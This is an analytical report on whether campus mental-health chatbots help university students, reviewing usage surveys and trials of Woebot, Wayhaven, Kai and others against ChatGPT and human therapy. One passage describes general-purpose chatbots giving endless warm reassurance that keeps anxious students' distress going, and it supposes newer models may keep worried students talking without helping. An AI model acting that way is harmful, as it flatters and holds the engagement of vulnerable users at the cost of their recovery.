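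RAND's earlier survey found a rate of 13.1%, and the release says the increase took a year. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates the earlier survey to February and March 2025, about nine months before the later one. In the earlier survey, RAND asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and in the later one it added "stressed". Some of the apparent growth may come from this broader question, since plenty of young people are stressed without being sad or angry.

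In the later survey, McBain and colleagues also found higher chatbot use among people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health. They surveyed each person only once, so the result cannot show whether using chatbots makes people more or less likely to seek professional care.

Smaller studies vary even more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of its first-year applied psychology students had used chatbots for such support, compared with 5% of 428 American students in early 2024. Psychology students may be unusually curious about these tools, and use has grown since 2024. Neuroscience News reports a figure of 18% in Healthy Minds data from 2024–25, which covered 675 students at two institutions.

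About one in four students probably uses AI for their mental health in a given half-year, though one in six or one in three would not be surprising. The surveys are more consistent about who these students are. At Bath, in the Healthy Minds data and in Cibyl's survey, use was highest among those in the worst mental health. Cibyl found it especially common among people with no friends or poor friendships, and nine of its respondents described using AI to get through an acute crisis. Students evidently use general-purpose chatbots for more serious problems than the mild cases for which Houston and Dartmouth intend theirs.

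### When the alternative is ChatGPT

If a quarter of students already use AI for support, many of those who open a campus chatbot would otherwise have opened ChatGPT. The university then has to show that its chatbot is better than ChatGPT, not just better than no support. Advocates of campus chatbots, however, often picture a student who would otherwise have nobody to turn to.

The withdrawal of one well-being chatbot gives some idea of what people do without a purpose-built tool. In January 2026 Slingshot AI withdrew its app, Ash, from the UK, where it was unclear whether regulators would treat a well-being chatbot as a medical device. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, asked former users where they had gone for support since. Of these users, 27% had relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 16% on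 friends, family or a partner, 8% on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service. Another 26% had sought no support.

Only 5.3% of the people invited took part, and they had used Ash far more than those who did not respond. Of the participants, 12% were aged 18 to 24. The lead author worked for Slingshot, which has an interest in showing that people suffer without its product. The broad result is still believable. Without a purpose-built chatbot, people in this group were about as likely to turn to ChatGPT or a similar program as to nothing, and they seldom turned to a professional.

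A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 students take up a campus chatbot, and that it lowers their PHQ-9 scores by 2 points compared with no help. Without it, 50 of them would have done nothing and 50 would have used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT would have lowered scores by 1.5 points, the campus chatbot adds 2 points of improvement for half the students and only 0.5 for the rest:

average benefit = (50 × 2 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 1.25 points

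If ChatGPT would instead have raised scores by 1 point, by making students' worries worse, the campus chatbot is 3 points better for that half, and the average benefit is 2.5 points. The value of the university's chatbot therefore depends heavily on how good or bad ChatGPT is for distressed students, which can't be measured by a trial that compares the campus chatbot with no treatment.

Students whom researchers assign to a waiting list can now use ChatGPT while they wait, so the comparison group in a new trial may include chatbot users. If ChatGPT helps them, the trial will find a smaller effect than it would have before ChatGPT existed.

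Many students also combine chatbots with human help. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that students treated generative AI as a complement to therapy, while adults in a national sample treated it as a substitute. A student who already sees a counselor might use the campus chatbot only in place of ChatGPT between sessions.

### Safer than ChatGPT?

The usual argument for licensing a chatbot is that students will talk to some AI about their problems anyway, so the university should give them one that it has examined. Chris Dawe, an administrator at Houston, described this as a duty to "guide them toward safer, more effective tools like Wayhaven". Ashleigh Golden, a co-founder of Wayhaven and its chief clinical officer, made the clinical argument in an article for people who run online courses.

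Golden worries mainly about reassurance. A student might lie awake after a party and ask ChatGPT whether they said the wrong thing. It answers warmly and at length, the student feels better, and twenty minutes later they ask the same question, slightly reworded. A friend would eventually lose patience, but a general-purpose chatbot keeps answering and may offer to explore the matter further. Because each answer brings relief, the student learns to ask for reassurance instead of tolerating doubt. Clinicians use the term "accommodation" for well-intended responses that keep distress going. According to Golden, a well-designed chatbot would point out the pattern and direct the student to something outside the conversation, such as a club or a professor's office hours.

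This mechanism is plausible, though Golden concedes that there is no long-term research on it yet. A plausible mechanism is not enough to show that Wayhaven is "safer," and the open trial of Wayhaven did not compare it with ChatGPT or anything else. Golden also grants that general-purpose products could adopt the same safeguards. Wayhaven's advantage would then be limited to campus-specific features, such as providing the counseling center's number.

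The argument also depends on students switching to the campus chatbot, and Furman's experience suggests that most will not. Stamatis and colleagues found that former Ash users who turned to general-purpose AI cited instant access (78%) and cost (74%) far more often than they said it was more helpful than the alternatives (18.5%). A free campus chatbot can match ChatGPT on speed and price, but students who already have ChatGPT open still have little reason to look for it. If only 8% of students use a vetted chatbot regularly, it protects very few of them from the unvetted one.

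Those who do use it may trust it too much. Furman's coach is named after the university's sports teams, and Dartmouth wants Evergreen to sound like a trusted peer. A student who finds a chatbot on the university's website might reasonably assume that the counseling center has tested it, that somebody will notice if a conversation turns alarming, and that what they type is as private as what they tell a counselor. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Students could also easily take "safer than ChatGPT" to mean "safe", although Liaw warned against using such tools in high-risk situations at all. Students who would be somewhat suspicious of ChatGPT's advice may be less cautious when the advice comes from their university.

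A university's name can evidently put students off a chatbot as well as attract them. Dartmouth's student newspaper discovered that the university's Evergreen project had paid the author of a favorable opinion piece for the time he spent on it. Then three student employees admitted using AI to write dialogues that Evergreen had promoted as the work of students. Lisa Marsch, who leads the project, said this broke the rules but later added that it might not be much of a problem, given how carefully experts review each script. She is probably right about safety, but Evergreen's slogan is "Built by students, for students", and Ribble told LearningWell that the project had little student support.

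A university can address misplaced trust in a chatbot by publishing information that lets students judge it for themselves. Golden proposes asking whether licensed clinicians helped throughout a product's design, whether published or openly reported evidence shows that it works, and whether it gets worried students to campus services. Golden has a product to sell, but these are sensible questions. A university could publish the answers, along with how many students use the chatbot and what happens to them afterward.

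### When the university supplies the general-purpose chatbot

When a university gives everyone a general-purpose chatbot for coursework, students no longer choose only between a vetted campus chatbot and an unvetted outside one. Bentley University, which piloted a mental health chatbot, also supplies one for writing and coding. Its *AI Tools* lists Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that people open with their university accounts. Dartmouth is partnering with the AI company Anthropic and may bring its technology into much of campus life, while separately raising millions for Evergreen.

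If a university gave all its students access to ChatGPT, some would use it for their mental health, as students elsewhere do, and the university could no longer say they had found it on their own. The counseling center would also find it awkward to warn students against a program the computing department had just given them. Unearned trust would be a worse problem than with Wayhaven, because the university would have examined ChatGPT for data security and usefulness in coursework, and students could easily take that as approval for every other use.

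Students would also be confused about privacy. Bentley tells people to stay logged in to their university accounts so that Copilot's data protection applies. That protection covers how the company handles what they type, but it does not give students the confidentiality of a counseling session. Students might also worry that the university can read these conversations and move the most sensitive ones to a private account, where the university's safeguards would not apply.

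Supplying the chatbot gives the university some influence that it lacks over students' private accounts. It can ask the vendor to include the counseling center's hours and crisis number in the chatbot's standing instructions, and to have the chatbot suggest talking to a person when a student keeps returning to the same worry. This might reach more students than a separate wellness app, because they would already be using the chatbot for coursework. The university would also be acknowledging that it expects students to bring their distress to a program it bought for essays and problem sets. It would need to find out beforehand how that program responds to a student in danger.

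## Whether chatbots reduce symptoms: trials against waiting lists, reading material and other chatbots

University students who use a mental health chatbot for a few weeks tend to finish with somewhat fewer symptoms than students who get nothing or something to read, according to an October 2026 review of trials by Shao and colleagues. The review also found that most of the difference disappears when the comparison group has a chatbot too. Compared with a waiting list or light reading material, chatbots had an average effect of *g* = −0.41 on depression (three comparisons) and −0.44 on anxiety (four), where a minus sign means fewer symptoms. Compared with another chatbot, the effects were 0.17 and 0.19, slightly in the other program's favor, but these come from only two trials and could easily be chance. The same program can therefore count as effective or ineffective depending on what the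 comparison group received.

### How the reviewers reached these figures

For each trial, Shao and colleagues took the two groups' average scores at the end of treatment and converted the difference into an effect size. They then combined the trials in a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

weight = 1 / (chance variance within the trial + variance between trials)

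The first variance shrinks as a trial grows, so large trials count for more. The second allows for real differences in how well the chatbots work. For depression, the reviewers detected no such differences, so the largest trial had the most influence. It tested the generative chatbot Kai on 995 students in three groups, and Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* calls the benefits modest. Of the other two trials, one tested MISHA, a Swiss stress-coaching program, and the other tested a Japanese chatbot. The average of −0.41 is probably close to Kai's result.

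For depression, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from −0.56 to −0.27 against waiting lists, so some benefit is likely. Against another chatbot, it runs from −0.58 to 0.91. Much of that width comes from having only two trials, for which the reviewers' method multiplies the standard error by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large collection of trials. "No reliable benefit" here means that the data fit a useful advantage and a serious disadvantage equally well. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the waiting-list comparison and very low for the comparison with another chatbot.

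The reviewers screened 3,294 records and list ten main randomized trials, but only six of these are included in any average. A trial qualified only if its report gave the mean, the standard deviation and the number of students in each group at the end of treatment. The Woebot trial did not give these in a usable form, and neither did trials of three Chinese chatbots, XiaoE, XiaoNan and Psy-Bot. A well-run trial could be excluded because of how its results were reported. The rule stops the reviewers from averaging figures that measure different things, but it leaves them with very few trials. They were more lenient with a trial of the chatbot Tess in Argentina. Its anxiety result is one of the four in the anxiety average, although their own table treats it as fit only for a secondary check because so many students dropped out.

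Earlier reviews were less strict, and their results vary more. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) compared 14 of them. A review of 32 trials, mostly with adults well past college age, found an effect of 0.29 on both depression and anxiety. Another, of people aged 12 to 25, found 0.61 for depression and almost nothing, 0.06, for anxiety. Both reviews mixed waiting lists, information sheets and active treatments in their comparison groups, which could account for much of the disagreement. A third review covered 44,773 people, but only 127 of them were in control groups.

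*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* (Nyakhar and Wang, 2025) is the best-known earlier review of college students. Four of its nine studies were not randomized trials, and the reviewers rated only two of the nine as good in quality. Its main result, a significant improvement in eight of the nine studies, therefore seems stronger than the newer review's result but rests on weak evidence. The largest effect, *d* = 2.79, is a before-and-after change in students who spent a week with a social robot called Jibo, so it includes recovery and enthusiasm as well as any benefit from the robot. According to the University of Florida's *Ph.D. student investigates mental health AI chatbots tailored to college students* (2026), the review also left out general-purpose generative chatbots, the kind most students use.

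### Woebot and other chatbots against reading material

In early 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, from Stanford and the company behind Woebot, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media. They gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and sent the other 36 a link to a free government e-book about depression in college students. At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 depression scale and the e-book group 13.7 (*d* = 0.44). Woebot had no advantage on anxiety, though three-quarters of participants had started with severe symptoms.

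The improvement in depression was also uneven across symptoms. Among Woebot users, scores for moving slowly or being restless changed by far the most (*d* = 2.09), while those for feeling down (0.14) and sleep (0.12) hardly changed. With 34 people this may be noise, but one would expect a treatment for depression to do more for low mood.

Unlike the e-book, Woebot taught CBT, replied to what students wrote, and sent them a reminder every day or two. Any of these differences could have produced the result. The researchers also could not check who had read the e-book, though 13 people left comments detailed enough to suggest that they had.

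*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of conversation separately. In the study, 209 college students used AirHeart, an app in which a virtual coach teaches CBT. The coach asked some students questions, which they answered aloud, and only talked to the others. Depression fell slightly across the whole sample, from 6.4 to 5.5 on the PHQ-8, but conversation made no significant difference. No group went without the app, so the drop may be ordinary recovery. The result doesn't support the idea that conversation is what helps, though students who started with such low scores had little room to improve.

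Self-help reading can also reduce symptoms. Nyakhar and Wang report that Chinese students who received it for 16 weeks improved by about 3 points on the PHQ-9, while users of the chatbot XiaoNan improved by about 5. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (2021), Klos, Escoredo and colleagues gave Argentine students either Tess or a book on depression for eight weeks. By Nyakhar and Wang's calculation, the groups differed by 0.50 on anxiety but 0.09 on depression, the opposite of the Woebot result. Chatbots seem to do somewhat better than reading material, but these trials are too small to show which symptoms they relieve.

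### When both groups talk to a program

Bird, Mansell and colleagues (2018), in *Manage Your Life Online*, compared two text programs in a single session. MYLO asks questions meant to make people see a problem differently. In a sample conversation, a user feels helpless about their mother's illness, and MYLO asks why this is important to them. The comparison program was ELIZA, from the 1960s. In its sample conversation, a user mentions their father and ELIZA replies, "Your father?"

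The 171 participants were students and staff recruited at two English universities. Each chose a problem and rated their distress about it from 0 to 10. Average distress fell from 6.4 to 5.1 after MYLO and from 6.3 to 5.5 after ELIZA, and continued to fall in both groups over the next two weeks. The difference between the groups was not significant, but MYLO's users rated it as more helpful and spent an average of 13 minutes with it, compared with 5 minutes for ELIZA's users.

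Writing a problem down and answering almost any question about it may bring some relief, or distress about a particular problem may fade within two weeks whatever people do. Bird and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no group without a program. Either way, students can prefer a program and spend longer with it without getting measurably more out of it.

This trial also explains part of the odd result in ELIZA's favor in the review by Shao and colleagues. MYLO's users started out more depressed than ELIZA's, at 11.8 against 9.6 on the trial's depression scale, and finished at 10.0 against 8.6. MYLO's users therefore improved by 1.8 points and ELIZA's by 1.0, but the reviewers compared only the final scores, so the trial counts slightly against MYLO.

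Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a more current comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults, with an average age of 38, to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that uses solution-focused therapy, in which the client defines a goal and looks for a small step toward it. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

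ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more on the PHQ-9 than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.47), and ChatGPT users by 2.47 points more (*d* = 0.44). The 0.2-point difference between the chatbots was far from significant. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The trial does not prove that the two are equally good, because its confidence interval allows for an advantage of more than 2 points for either one. But it gives no reason to think that a therapy chatbot is much better than ChatGPT at easing low mood in adults without a serious condition.

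If Kuta and colleagues' figures held for students, a campus chatbot would add almost nothing for those who already use ChatGPT. The case for offering one would then depend on its safety in a crisis, which the trial did not test.

A purpose-built chatbot might still be worth having if students used it more consistently, but the evidence on this conflicts. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users had to redeem a promotional code first, which may have put some off. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the reverse among 45 undergraduates learning mindfulness skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. Over 30 days, students with a chatbot designed around that therapy kept up their practice in 71% of weeks, compared with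 42% for those with an ordinary generative chatbot and 53% for those with plain web pages. The three groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness, control of emotions or mood, but with about 15 students in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

### Three recent student trials

Cachia and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of a generative chatbot on campus. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at two universities and a community college to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks in fall 2024. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, suggests short activities such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. Students with the app reported better mood by the end (*d* = 0.33), a greater sense of belonging and less loneliness. Their scores for mindfulness and general flourishing held steady, while the waiting group's scores fell.

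Flourish had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general. The researchers point out that the students were not already unwell and that the app tries to build strengths instead of treating symptoms. Both points are fair, but they also make Flourish a poor example of a substitute for counseling, since few students seek counseling because they lack positive feelings.

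The evidence for the benefits Flourish did show is also weak. A *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *P* value is below .05. For the main outcomes that Flourish improved, the *P* values for the difference between groups in change over time were between .02 and .05. None of these results would remain significant after the strictest standard correction for testing eight outcomes, though most point in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. The abstract also lists greater closeness to the community as a significant benefit, but its *P* value was .07.

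The Japanese chatbot in the depression average delivers the Unified Protocol, a form of CBT that treats anxiety, depression and related problems together. Shao and colleagues describe it as a hybrid of generative and rule-guided methods. University students used it for eight weeks, with a follow-up at twelve weeks, in a four-group trial that included a waiting list and a chat-only group. The reviewers used only the comparison with the waiting list. The comparison with the chat-only group would have been more informative for a university, because it comes closer to showing whether the therapy helps more than having something to talk to. Researchers also compared XiaoE with a general chatbot and an e-book, but reported the results in a form the reviewers could not pool. The reviewers' finding on how chatbots compare with each other therefore comes entirely from MYLO and ELIZA, neither of which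 resembles anything a university would license today.

Wayhaven, which Houston and Furman have licensed, has the weakest evidence of the three. The one-week trial by Reyes-Portillo and colleagues had no comparison group, and its 50 students had about two sessions each, averaging about 15 minutes. Mean depression fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on the PHQ-8 and anxiety from 14.0 to 9.8 on the GAD-7, larger drops than most trials find. But the researchers enrolled only students with elevated scores, which tend to fall on their own. Eighteen of the 50 were already receiving mental health treatment, though adjusting for this did not change the results much. Nine did not return for the last survey, and the study took place early in the fall semester, when some students may have felt better because they were settling in.

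In the abstract, the researchers describe an increase in agency, a student's belief that they can start and pursue goals, as significant but give *P* = .32, which is far from significant. The value is probably a misprint for about .03, because the full results give a test statistic of 2.17 and a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.23, which excludes zero. The effect is still tiny, since time accounts for less than 1% of the variation in agency. The paper has other slips, including a top anxiety score of 23 on a scale that ends at 21 and two different starting averages for well-being. These don't change its main findings, but a university relying on this study should read more than the abstract.

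### Why the results may look better than they are

Students in a waiting-list trial know whether they have been given the chatbot. Those who get it expect it to help, and those who have to wait know they are missing out. In *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2013), the first pilot comparing MYLO with ELIZA, with 48 students, those who expected more from solving problems with a computer found MYLO more helpful and their problems closer to solved. Participants in the trial by Kuta and colleagues mostly had favorable views of AI, and the most enthusiastic were the most likely to complete the final survey. Comparing two chatbots removes much of this bias because both groups expect some help, which may be one reason the advantage is smaller in such trials.

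Dropout can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. If 100 students start using a chatbot, 40 find it useless and leave, and the remaining 60 improve by 4 points, an analysis of those who stayed shows a 4-point improvement. If the 40 who left did not improve, the average for all 100 is 2.4 points. In the Woebot trial, 31% of the e-book group and 9% of the Woebot group did not provide final data. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that students who left would have scored like similar students who stayed. Bird and colleagues heard from only 67 of their 171 participants after two weeks and used everyone else's last available answers. Kuta and colleagues give inconsistent counts, which put dropout at either 37% or 52%. Nyakhar and Wang found dropout rates of up to 61%.

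The main results also rely on participants' own reports, usually from a questionnaire on a phone or laptop. In the Wayhaven study, average anxiety on the GAD-7 had fallen by almost 3 points right after the first conversation. The questionnaire normally asks about the past two weeks. The researchers adjusted that period, but an anxiety disorder does not resolve in fifteen minutes, so students were probably reporting that they felt calmer at that moment. Feeling calmer has some value, but it is different from recovering. Ratings by a clinician who did not know which group a student was in would help to separate the two, and Shao and colleagues recommend that future trials include clinician ratings.

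People with a stake in the product helped write many of these studies. Studies of Woebot, Flourish and Wayhaven had company employees among their authors. Authors from X2AI, the maker of Tess, worked on both the Argentine trial and an earlier American one, *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018). A company has an interest in choosing an easy comparator and may be slow to publish a disappointing trial. Its involvement doesn't make the findings false, and Cachia and colleagues openly reported the lack of effect on depression and published their data. The usual statistical checks for unpublished trials need about ten comparisons, and Shao and colleagues never had more than four.

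Most trials also end too soon to show whether any benefit lasts. Fitzpatrick and colleagues stopped measuring after two to three weeks and Reyes-Portillo and colleagues after one week, while a semester lasts about fifteen. Tieu and colleagues describe a review of 32 trials that found significant short-term benefits but no significant long-term ones. Few trials have measured long-term effects, so the benefit may last even though no one has shown it. A university that buys a year's license is still paying for many months that the research hardly covers.

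Some trials exclude the students counseling centers worry about most. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone who scored above 14 on the PHQ-9 or reported any thoughts of death or self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the findings apply mainly to milder cases.

These trials may understate how well today's chatbots work because they tested older technology. Woebot, MYLO and Tess followed scripts. The Flourish and ChatMind trials are more recent, but they took place in late 2024 and early 2025, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the ChatMind trial. Newer models converse better and may help more, but they may also be better at keeping a worried student talking without helping. Only new trials can show which effect is larger.

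### What an effect of 0.4 means for one student

The worked example in the first section assumed a standard deviation of 5 points on the PHQ-9. The figures from Kuta and colleagues imply a value nearer 5.7, so an effect of 0.41 comes to

0.41 × 5.7 = 2.3 points

Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that matters clinically. Both of their chatbots fell short of that threshold, and so did Woebot when compared with the e-book.

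That threshold is meant for one person's change, so it is a little too strict for a group average. An average of 2.3 points can include students who improve by 6 and others who don't improve at all, or get worse. Suppose that after a month the waiting group averages 13 and the chatbot group 10.7, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.7. About 30% of the waiting group would then score below 10, the cutoff for clinical concern, compared with about 45% of the chatbot group. That is roughly 15 more students in every 100, though many of them would be only just below the cutoff.

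The same effect looks weaker when one compares individuals. If one picked a student at random from each group, the chatbot user would have the lower score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect.

### Small effects across a whole campus

In response to the criticism that these effects are small, Reyes-Portillo and colleagues argue that a cheap program can do a lot of good by helping many people a little. Even a small shift in a population's average score can noticeably change the number of people at the severe end. They add that some students will accept brief, light help but nothing more intensive. The argument is sound in principle, and public health routinely relies on it.

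It depends on reach, however, and few students use these programs once they are available. Suppose that a university has 10,000 students, 34% of whom have symptoms of depression, as in the latest national survey. That makes 3,400 students. At Furman, according to Holt and colleagues, about 8% of first-year students surveyed used Wayhaven a few times a month or more. If the same share of the 3,400 did so, 272 students with symptoms would be regular users. If each gained the 2.3 points that trials against waiting lists suggest, the average improvement among all students with symptoms would be

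(272 × 2.3) / 3,400 = 0.18 points

A change of that size would go unnoticed in a campus survey and is far too small to substantially reduce the number of students with severe symptoms. By the estimate above, about 40 more students would fall below the cutoff than if the university had offered nothing. Those students would really benefit, but the mental health of the campus as a whole would hardly change.

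Even this is generous, because it assumes that a few visits a month do as much good as the more frequent use in trials. Woebot's users checked in 12 times in two weeks. Researchers also remind participants, pay them or give them course credit, and still struggle to keep them using the chatbots. In the Flourish trial, only 43% of students met the recommended two days of use a week throughout. The average of 3.5 days a week reported earlier looks too high, since the paper's two-week figures add up to about 16 days over six weeks, or 2.6 a week.

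The estimate also assumes that the 272 students would otherwise have had no help. If half of them would have used ChatGPT instead, and the campus chatbot is only 0.2 points better than ChatGPT, as ChatMind was in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the average gain per user falls from 2.3 points to 1.25.

The case for chatbots is stronger on cost than on scale. If the license costs $30,000 a year, that is $3 per enrolled student, the figure a vendor might quote, but about $110 per regular user with symptoms and $750 for each of the 40 students whose symptoms drop below the cutoff. Many administrators would still consider that good value. If half the users would have turned to ChatGPT anyway, the cost per student helped roughly doubles.

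On these assumptions, a university would gain more by getting distressed students to use its chatbot than by switching to a slightly better one. Raising regular use from 8% to 16% would double the benefit, while the few trials that compare chatbots with each other give little reason to expect a large gain from switching.

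## Whether chatbots match human help: trials against group therapy and counseling referrals

A chatbot can substitute for a counselor only if students do about as well with it as they would with a counselor. A trial against a waiting list can't show this, and the student trials that Shao and colleagues averaged compare chatbots only with waiting lists, reading material or each other. Some researchers instead compare a chatbot's results with published figures for therapy. Kuta and colleagues note that the effects they found for ChatMind and ChatGPT on depression lie within the range typical of psychotherapy, 0.11 to 0.61. But patients in a therapy trial may be much sicker than volunteers for an app study, and their comparison group may have received something different. To learn whether a chatbot matches a counselor, researchers have to randomly assign similar students to one or the other.

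### Better, no worse, or not shown to differ

In a hypothetical trial of this kind, chatbot users finish with PHQ-9 scores 0.2 points higher (very slightly worse) than students who saw a counselor, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 5. With 40 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 points in the chatbot's favor to 2.4 points in the counselor's. This trial does not show a difference, but its results are also consistent with the chatbot being clearly worse. With 500 students in each group, the interval runs from 0.4 points in the chatbot's favor to 0.8 in the counselor's, which rules out a large disadvantage for the chatbot.

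Before researchers can call a chatbot "no worse" than a counselor, or noninferior, they have to decide how large a disadvantage they would accept. This limit is the margin, and they should set it before they see the results. The test is then

upper limit of (chatbot score − counselor score) < margin

Both trials found the same average difference, but with a margin of 1.5 points, the large trial passes and the small one fails. Saying the chatbot is better is a stronger claim, because it requires the whole interval to lie below zero. If the chatbot and the counselor were equally effective, a trial would need about 175 students in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with that margin.

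Researchers usually base the margin on how much the human treatment is known to help. If counseling beats no treatment by 3 points, a chatbot within 1.5 points of counseling keeps at least half the benefit. This reasoning fails if counseling did not help in the trial itself, because a useless chatbot would then also count as "no worse." Researchers can check whether counseling helped by including a third group that gets no treatment.

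Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, included an untreated group but had only 30 people in each arm. The 90 participants were young adults in China with at least mild anxiety, and 82 were students. One group had two hour-long CBT sessions a week by text with a chatbot for four weeks. Another had the same number of sessions with trained undergraduates, who pretended to be an AI so that both groups would have the same expectations. Anxiety on the GAD-7 fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the student counselors, but neither group ended with significantly less anxiety than the untreated group. When the researchers excluded the three participants who had quit, the student counselors did significantly better than no treatment, so the result of this small trial depended on whether those three people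 were counted.

This does not show that the chatbot equals a student counselor. If the standard deviation is again 5, the confidence interval around any difference between two groups of 30 extends about 2.6 points each way. Participants who had unknowingly talked to a person rated the benefit at 63.7 out of 75, compared with 54.0 for those who talked to the chatbot.

The trial's design put both the chatbot and the counselors at a disadvantage. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the researchers switched it off outside scheduled sessions, so it lost its main advantage over a person. The counselors had to imitate a machine's style, and their clients lacked whatever comfort comes from knowing that a human is listening. The paper's dates also conflict. It reports that the trial ran between August and October 2024, but also that the researchers decided whom to include in April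 2024, after they had collected the data.

*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes an older trial in which four weeks of Woebot, the rule-based CBT program, were "noninferior" to a standard CBT group led by a clinician. The trial's researchers compared average depression scores before and after treatment, and the number of participants with elevated depression. According to the review, they reported neither an effect size nor a significance test. Without a confidence interval to compare with a noninferiority margin, "noninferior" means only that the results looked similar, which could easily happen by chance in a small trial.

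### The Kai trial

The large trial of Kai, mentioned earlier for its weight in the average effect on depression, also compared the chatbot with group therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report on 995 distressed university students in Israel who were randomly assigned to Kai for 12 weeks (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328).

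The same team, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, gives more detail in a July paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), which describes 977 students under the same registration number. This is almost certainly the same trial, although the researchers don't explain what happened to the other 18 students. Kai, which works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies, checks in every morning and evening, and remembers earlier conversations. The researchers asked students to use it at least three times a week. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with a licensed clinical psychologist and covered much the same techniques.

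After 12 weeks, Kai users' anxiety had improved by 2.17 points more than among students in group therapy and 2.15 points more than among those on the waiting list. Their depression had improved by 1.99 points more than on the waiting list, but not significantly more than in group therapy. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ among the three groups. Kai users also gained more in well-being than either comparison group.

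HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that among students who began the trial with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57.9% of the Kai group had dropped below that cutoff by the end, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The July paper gives slightly lower shares for all three groups. It also reports that 46.5% of Kai users who started above the depression cutoff fell below it, compared with 26.4% in group therapy and 14.1% on the waiting list.

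Students used Kai far more than first-years at Furman used Wayhaven. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), Kai users averaged 18.6 messages and 83 minutes a week over three active days, and 61% were still active in the twelfth week. They received academic credit and automatic reminders, so a university should expect less use. Four Kai users and five students in group therapy had a brief increase in distress, and there were no serious adverse events.

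Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent Kai more messages improved more, and they suggest that engagement causes the improvement. It might, but people also stop using a program that isn't helping them, which would produce the same pattern.

Three months after treatment ended, Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety by 1.65 points and the waiting list by 2.08, ReachMD reports. It outperformed the waiting list on depression by 1.79 points. About 35% of each group had stopped answering by then, according to Psychiatric News. The benefit may have lasted, but those who stopped may have fared differently.

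### What Kai's lead on anxiety proves

Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety. The July paper puts both groups' scores at almost exactly the same level after 12 weeks:

| Average score | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
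| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression, waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

For anxiety, then, neither of the trial's two comparison groups received an effective treatment. Kai outperformed a form of therapy that wasn't working, so we can't infer that it would match one that works.

Why the therapy failed is unclear. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so absence does not explain it. The groups had about 20 members, compared with five to ten in the campus groups described earlier, and a shy student can easily say nothing for 90 minutes in a group that large. Some students also found the commute and the fixed hour a burden. In the July paper, 91.1% of the therapy students called the sessions helpful, even though the group's average anxiety had risen by more than a point. Approval is therefore poor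 evidence that a treatment worked, and that applies equally to Kai, whose users were just as pleased with it.

Groups of this size also use very little of a psychologist's time. Twelve 90-minute sessions take 18 hours, or 0.9 hours for each of 20 students, excluding preparation and supervision. A student who has five individual sessions uses about five hours. The "human help" in this trial was therefore itself a quite extreme way of stretching scarce staff, and few students who ask a counseling center for an appointment have it in mind.

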